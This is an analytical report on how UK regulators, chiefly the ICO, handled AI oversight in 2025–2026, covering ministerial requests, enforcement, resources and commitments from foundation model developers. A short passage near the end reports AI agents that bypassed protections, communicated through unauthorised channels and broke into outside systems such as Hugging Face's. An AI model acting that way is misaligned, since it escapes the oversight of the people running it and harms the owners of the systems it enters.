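On 28 January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to nineteen regulators, asking each to publish a plan by May and to report every year after that (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). The plan could cover guidance, sandboxes, and whether the regulator might make anonymised or synthetic data available to developers. It could also deal with products that keep changing after approval, a practical problem for a medicines regulator that approves one version of a diagnostic tool and then finds doctors using another.

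| | February 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To show how regulators were applying the white paper | To help people and businesses adopt AI safely, and so raise growth |
| Recipients | 13 regulators | 19 regulators |
| The five principles | The framework for the whole request | Not mentioned |
| Staff, budget and skills | Figures suggested | Not requested |
| Deadline | 30 April 2024 | May 2026 |
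| Later reporting | None, though regulators could describe their plans for the next year | Every year, with metrics, on how regulation had enabled innovation and growth |

The biggest change is that Kendall and Kyle wrote to nineteen regulators about AI without mentioning the five principles, although Labour had not abolished them. The ministers did say that people would adopt AI only if they were confident it was safe. However, they asked for annual reports on innovation and growth, which a regulator could provide in full without saying whether AI had harmed anyone in its field.

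The list of recipients changed too. New recipients included the Civil Aviation Authority, the Care Quality Commission and Natural England. Ofcom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Equality and Human Rights Commission had received the 2024 letter but not this one. DSIT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) explains that the nineteen work in sectors where AI has the most potential. That is a good reason to include the water regulator, but leaving out the equality regulator makes less sense, because discrimination is one of people's main fears about AI in hiring and lending. The omission meant that ministers were not asking for the commission's plans, although its powers were unaffected.

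DSIT described the request more firmly than Kendall and Kyle had made it. Its web page said that regulators "must" report every year, whereas the two ministers had written "we are asking". Neither version cites a legal duty to comply. In March, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the letters had asked for "clear, ambitious goals". The published template does not contain that phrase, although departments did make small changes to individual letters.

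The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the ICO to consider the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, but Parliament never put the five principles into the regulator's legislation.

### The ICO's reply of May 2026

Paul Arnold, then the ICO's chief executive, replied on 29 May. According to Wiggin's *ICO outlines its role in enabling AI-powered innovation*, the ICO had two objectives for the year ahead. It wanted the public to understand and control how AI systems use their data, and organisations to know what the law requires when they use AI, including AI agents.

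Linkomies, in *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*, lists six commitments. The ICO would:

- write the code of practice
- publish guidance on AI agents
- help small firms and public bodies check AI products before they buy them
- work with large technology companies on the public's concerns
- produce a guide for the public on how AI tools use their data
- simplify and rename its sandbox and innovation services

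The ICO compared the public guide to the Green Cross Code, which taught British children how to cross the road. The comparison is a little weak because chatbot users, unlike children watching for cars, usually cannot see the risk, which is what the company does with their data. Advice to be careful therefore gives them limited protection.

Linkomies's list gives no deadline for any of the six. The code had by then appeared in the ICO's growth commitments, its June 2025 strategy and this reply. The ICO did agree to include progress in its quarterly reports, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments*. Ministers had asked for less frequent updates. The ICO also said that all its staff now had Microsoft's Copilot, according to GRC Report's *ICO Sets Out AI Agenda as UK Pushes for Growth*.

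Ten days after the reply, the government launched the advisory AI Growth Lab, in which several regulators together tell companies how existing rules apply to new uses of AI. It began with legal services and conveyancing, and the ICO (2026) named the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Legal Services Board and the Council for Licensed Conveyancers as its partners. The lab does a similar job to the DRCF hub, but these three regulators are not DRCF members. The advisory lab does not exempt anyone from the law, so it is more modest than the sandbox Edwards had proposed.

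### The AI strategy that has not appeared

In May the ICO promised more detail in a new AI strategy "in the coming months". It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. On 10 July it did publish a draft corporate strategy for 2026 to 2028, with trust and transparency in AI as one of four priorities, but that strategy covers the whole organisation and does not replace the promised AI work plan. Slaughter and May's *Summer data protection forecast* reports that pressure on resources had forced the ICO into "difficult choices and important trade-offs".

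*The ICO at a turning point* (Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues) reports that Edwards resigned in June during an independent workplace investigation. Arnold temporarily took over his responsibilities. The break-up of DSIT and the ICO's change to the Information Commission followed that summer. This disruption probably explains much of the delay. It also left the request for annual reports in an odd position, since Kendall's department no longer exists and Kyle is no longer business secretary.

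## Whether regulator-led oversight works

Critics of the UK's approach make four main complaints: some important uses of AI have no regulator of their own, existing regulators are short of money, the ICO rarely punishes anyone, and ministers want it to promote a technology it ought to police. The government or the ICO has an answer to each, and by late 2026 the ICO had done enough work on AI to test some of those answers.

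### Uses of AI without their own regulator

Britain's strongest regulators developed to oversee industries such as banking and medicines, but AI can do serious harm elsewhere. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, found large areas where no regulator was in overall charge. Nobody monitored recruitment and employment comprehensively. An uneven mix of bodies oversaw schools and police forces, and often no regulator directly oversaw how central government departments paid benefits or looked for tax fraud. In these areas people depend mainly on general laws such as the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and therefore on the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforce them.

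The institute asked the law firm AWO to work through three hypothetical cases: an employer using AI to manage shifts, a lender analysing applicants' biometric data before granting a mortgage, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) advising benefit claimants through a chatbot. AWO assumed that the government would carry out the white paper's proposals and pass the data protection bill then before Parliament.

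| AWO's assessment | Shift management | Mortgage application | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements the organisation must consider in advance | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Chance that a regulator prevents the harm | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Chance that the person can discover and prove the harm | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
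| Is it practical to use that right? | No | Yes | Yes |

The mortgage applicant is best protected because the Financial Conduct Authority concentrates on one sector and has strong powers, and because an ombudsman settles complaints about lenders for free. The worker would have to bring a court claim under data protection law, or go to an employment tribunal if one of the narrower employment or equality rights applied. The benefit claimant can realistically appeal, but only after the chatbot's bad advice has harmed them. AWO concluded that it was "not realistic" to expect the ICO and the equality commission to enforce the law completely enough to protect people reliably.

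Three hypothetical cases can't prove much about a whole economy, and that data protection bill never passed. But its replacement, the 2025 Act, also relaxed the rules on automated decisions, so AWO's view of the worker's position is probably still about right.

The government replied that regulators who know the setting judge AI's risks best. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed that this sectoral approach was right, according to *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of their May 2024 report. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers.

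This is a good argument for letting the financial regulator deal with AI in lending. It does not apply to workers whose shifts an algorithm manages, because no workplace regulator has the same knowledge and powers. The institute suggested a pilot AI ombudsman for people in that position, and perhaps a "backstop regulator" for sectors that no existing regulator fully covers.

Some commentators call the ICO the UK's de facto AI regulator and think it already provides a backstop. The best evidence for this view is the case of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that people could use to produce sexualised images. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers the social network X, where such images can spread. But Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* explains that the Act did not regulate chatbots that were not search services, did not let users share content with each other and could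 not generate pornography. The ICO was not restricted in this way, and in February 2026 it opened formal investigations into the companies behind X and Grok. The ICO (2026) said it would examine their legal bases for using personal data, their technical design choices and Grok's safeguards.

The ICO could therefore examine the model when Ofcom might not have been able to, but only because the images used real people's personal data. A chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice may still handle their data lawfully, in which case the ICO might have no grounds to examine it.

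The ICO has also done some work in the areas the institute named, including policing, where it audited South Wales, Gwent, Essex and Leicestershire police, four early adopters of facial recognition. *Objective 2*, a chapter on the ICO's work in 2025/26, calls the findings "encouraging" and says the forces had processes for identifying risks to lawfulness, fairness and accountability. This is useful, but a process for identifying risks does not show how often the cameras pick out the wrong person. The same chapter reports that accuracy was the public's main priority for regulating the technology.

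### Money and staff

In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators respond to AI. Three months later the Commons science committee called this "clearly insufficient" and asked for more, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024). Its chairman, Greg Clark, was comparing the regulators with the companies that develop AI.

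Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that the committee imagined splitting the sum equally among fourteen regulators, which would give each about £714,000. That might pay for ten specialists for a year. The committee also pointed out that austerity had already left regulators without enough money for their existing work.

The government described the £10 million as a way to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities, not as a permanent budget. It also planned to share expertise through the central functions. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the shared expertise but doubted it would be enough without significant new money for the regulators. It singled out the ICO and the equality commission as having remits too broad for their resources.

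Neither the government nor the ICO appears to have published the ICO's share of the fund or the number of its staff who work on AI. Annual fees from organisations that use personal data pay for most of the ICO's data protection work, so the fund was never going to be its main income. Without figures for AI, the best public evidence of the ICO's capacity is how it copes with complaints.

The ICO is coping badly with its complaints workload. It received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, almost twice as many as the year before, according to Bishop and colleagues. It assessed and responded to 27.4% of them within 90 days, against a target of 80%. It met its six-month deadline in 69.5% of cases, down from 98.4%. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) shows that it received 22,680 complaints in the last quarter, its highest quarterly total ever. By the end of March,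 the average open case was 124 days old, compared with 74 a year earlier.

Most of these complaints probably don't involve AI, but the same delay applies to those that do. If an applicant complains that software rejected her unfairly, the employer will usually have filled the job long before the ICO responds.

The ICO takes the rise in complaints as a sign that people know more about their rights, but its own survey does not support this very well. Its measure of public awareness of data rights stood at 16% in both 2024/25 and 2025/26, while complaints nearly doubled.

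Since 19 June 2026 the law has required organisations to have their own procedures for data protection complaints. The ICO expects them to try to resolve a dispute before it steps in, which may shorten its queue of complaints. The ICO has also changed how it decides which complaints to investigate, and critics have compared the new system to a "digital bin" for the public's concerns. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that the regulator faced a threat of legal action over the new system.

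### The enforcement record

On its campaign page *Reset the ICO*, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group accuses the ICO of issuing weak reprimands when it should impose fines. The group says the ICO took "regulatory action" in only one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. More than 70 organisations and experts have joined the group's demand for an inquiry.

The figure is striking but hard to interpret, because many complaints are about problems like a late reply to a data request, which a letter can often fix, and the ICO also opens cases without a complaint. Still, a company that read this figure would not be very worried about customer complaints.

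The ICO argues in its defence that fines are a poor measure of success. It would rather change an organisation's behaviour before anyone is harmed. Bishop and colleagues report that in 2025/26 the ICO used informal advice to close 91% of the data breaches that organisations reported to it, and formally investigated 2%. It also issued eight fines under the UK GDPR, totalling £32.4 million, and two enforcement notices.

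Almost all of that money came from six fines, none of them about AI. The ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million, the largest penalty, over children's data, and Capita £14 million after a cyber-attack. Another of the six companies is called MediaLab AI, but its fine was for its handling of children's data on Imgur, an image-sharing site.

#### Serco Leisure, Snap and Clearview AI

The ICO has taken formal action over AI and biometrics in a few earlier cases. The clearest success was against Serco Leisure, which used facial recognition and fingerprints to record staff attendance. In February 2024 the ICO imposed no fine but ordered Serco and several associated trusts to stop the practice and destroy data they had no legal duty to keep. They had collected biometric data from more than 2,000 people at 38 leisure centres without offering them a proper alternative, though ID cards would have been enough.

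In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app, because Snap seemed not to have assessed the privacy risks properly, particularly for children. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a penalty. Snap should have done that assessment before it made the chatbot available to children, though supporters of the ICO could call the result efficient.

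The Clearview AI case shows that a large fine may achieve little against a company willing to fight it. More than three years after fining Clearview £7.5 million, the ICO still had no final ruling that it could regulate the company.

#### The recruitment audits

The audits of recruitment tools were voluntary and seem to have achieved more. The ICO reported in November 2024 that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that other tools guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names. The suppliers accepted all of the ICO's recommendations.

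Working with suppliers makes sense because one corrected tool can improve hiring at hundreds of employers. However, these suppliers had agreed to be audited, and were probably more careful than those that refuse. Accepting a recommendation is also easier than carrying it out. In 2026, many employers were still not properly telling candidates about automated decisions, so the suppliers' improvements had not solved the problem among employers. The ICO wrote to 16 organisations likely to be making such decisions, and all of them promised to act on its recommendations.

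### What the foundation model developers promised

The ICO's largest AI project concerned the companies that train foundation models. Stephen Almond, then the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, summarised a consultation with more than 200 responses in *Generative AI developers, it’s time to tell people* (2024). He described a "serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data.

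In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise eleven AI developers. It chose them for their UK market share, their use of higher-risk training data and the risk that they would break the rules, according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten had made changes or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, because of the formal investigation into Grok, which was still open.

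The changes include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights and stricter assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain each purpose for which it uses their data while developing a model. Apple said it would add details of its training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and to its legitimate interests assessment, in which a company weighs its reasons for using data against the interests of the people concerned.

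Both examples are about documents. They still have some value, because people cannot object to a use of their data that they don't know about. But a company can describe its training much better without changing how it trains.

The ICO also admitted that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law. Special category data presents one of the hardest. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the legal conditions for using such data fits model development neatly. A developer that collects millions of web pages will almost inevitably pick up someone's post about their cancer or church, and it cannot ask everyone for consent. Filters help, but the developer may not know what it has collected until afterwards.

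The EU's data protection authorities have proposed a partial way out in draft guidelines. They would tolerate some accidental collection, case by case, if all four of these conditions held:

- The processing resembles what a search engine does.
- The developer did not intend to collect the sensitive data.
- It was genuinely difficult to know in advance that the data would be there.
- The developer takes measures to stop the data from spreading.

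The last condition matters because models can reveal their training data. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports the ICO's concern that outsiders can extract this data. It may include passwords and the keys that software uses to access other systems.

The ten companies' commitments show that the ICO can get the attention of the world's largest AI developers without a court case. They also give the ICO something to check, and it says it is monitoring progress. But they do not show that any of the ten now complies with the law. The total covers companies that have "made, or committed to make" changes, so it combines finished changes with promises and is a poor measure of how much has changed. A better test would be whether developers stop using people's data when asked, and the ICO would need to publish figures on that.

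"Voluntary" also needs some qualification, because the developers knew that the ICO could investigate them formally, as it was already doing with xAI, and the ICO had warned that it would intervene if companies went ahead without adequate safeguards. This threat probably helped, but it will help less if the Grok investigation drags on as the Clearview case has.

#### Questions about AI agents

The ICO has since made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute after reports that some AI agents had bypassed protections, communicated through unauthorised channels and got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance", according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026).

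This position is sensible because it stops a company from blaming its software. But these were enquiries, not formal investigations, and a break-in by an agent is mainly a problem of security and control. The ICO can ask whether the agent exposed anyone's personal data, but it has no general power to decide whether a company should have run the test.

### Regulator or promoter

Soon after the white paper appeared, five University of Bristol academics called the policy "innovation first" in a submission summarised in Sanchez-Graells's *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*. They argued that ministers planned to judge the framework by how well it served innovation, and that this would erode regulators' independence. They also objected that the government valued public trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI.

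Part of this prediction has come true, since the yearly figures that ministers requested in January 2026 cover innovation and growth but not harm. The ICO also has a legal duty to consider economic growth. A regulator can reasonably hope to be clear and quick, but attracting investment is a minister's job, and the ICO often sounds like a promoter. The ICO (2026) told the government that it took its responsibility to support growth "extremely seriously", and its account of 2025/26 said that the planned code of practice would make the UK "the destination of choice" for responsible AI developers.

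The ICO answers with its argument about trust and adoption, which would mean that there is no real conflict. A survey published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2023 provides some support for this. In it, 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59% wanted a clear way to appeal to a human against an AI decision.

The argument that protecting privacy builds trust and so encourages adoption works best for harms that people notice. If a chatbot leaks its users' messages, the users will leave, so the regulator serves growth by preventing the leak. But a person whose old forum posts helped to train a model will probably never find out, so the developer loses no customers. A regulator that protected privacy only to encourage adoption would have little reason to act. The ICO does not limit itself to that aim, and it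 did question developers about training data, but the trust argument does not justify those inquiries.

The ICO's actions are more reassuring than its statements, and suggest that ministers have not captured it. It opened the Grok investigation within weeks of the ministers' letter about AI and growth, and fined Reddit the same month. Its enquiries about AI agents included the AI Security Institute, which is part of the government.

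The ICO has been gentler with government departments. AWO found in 2023 that the ICO took a "light-touch" approach to public bodies, and thought this gave them less reason to comply. In January 2026, after several serious data breaches in government, the ICO and central government signed a memorandum of understanding that provides for common standards, training and annual reports. This may improve how departments handle data, but the DWP in AWO's chatbot case would still have little reason to fear a fine.

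Foundation models will be the harder test of the ICO's independence. When a whole industry's methods fit the law badly, a regulator can enforce the law and risk driving developers away, or it can ask the government to review the law. The ICO has raised the problem with ministers, which is reasonable because only Parliament can rewrite the rules on special category data. But those ministers want more AI investment, and people whose data is already in the models have no comparable representation in the talks.
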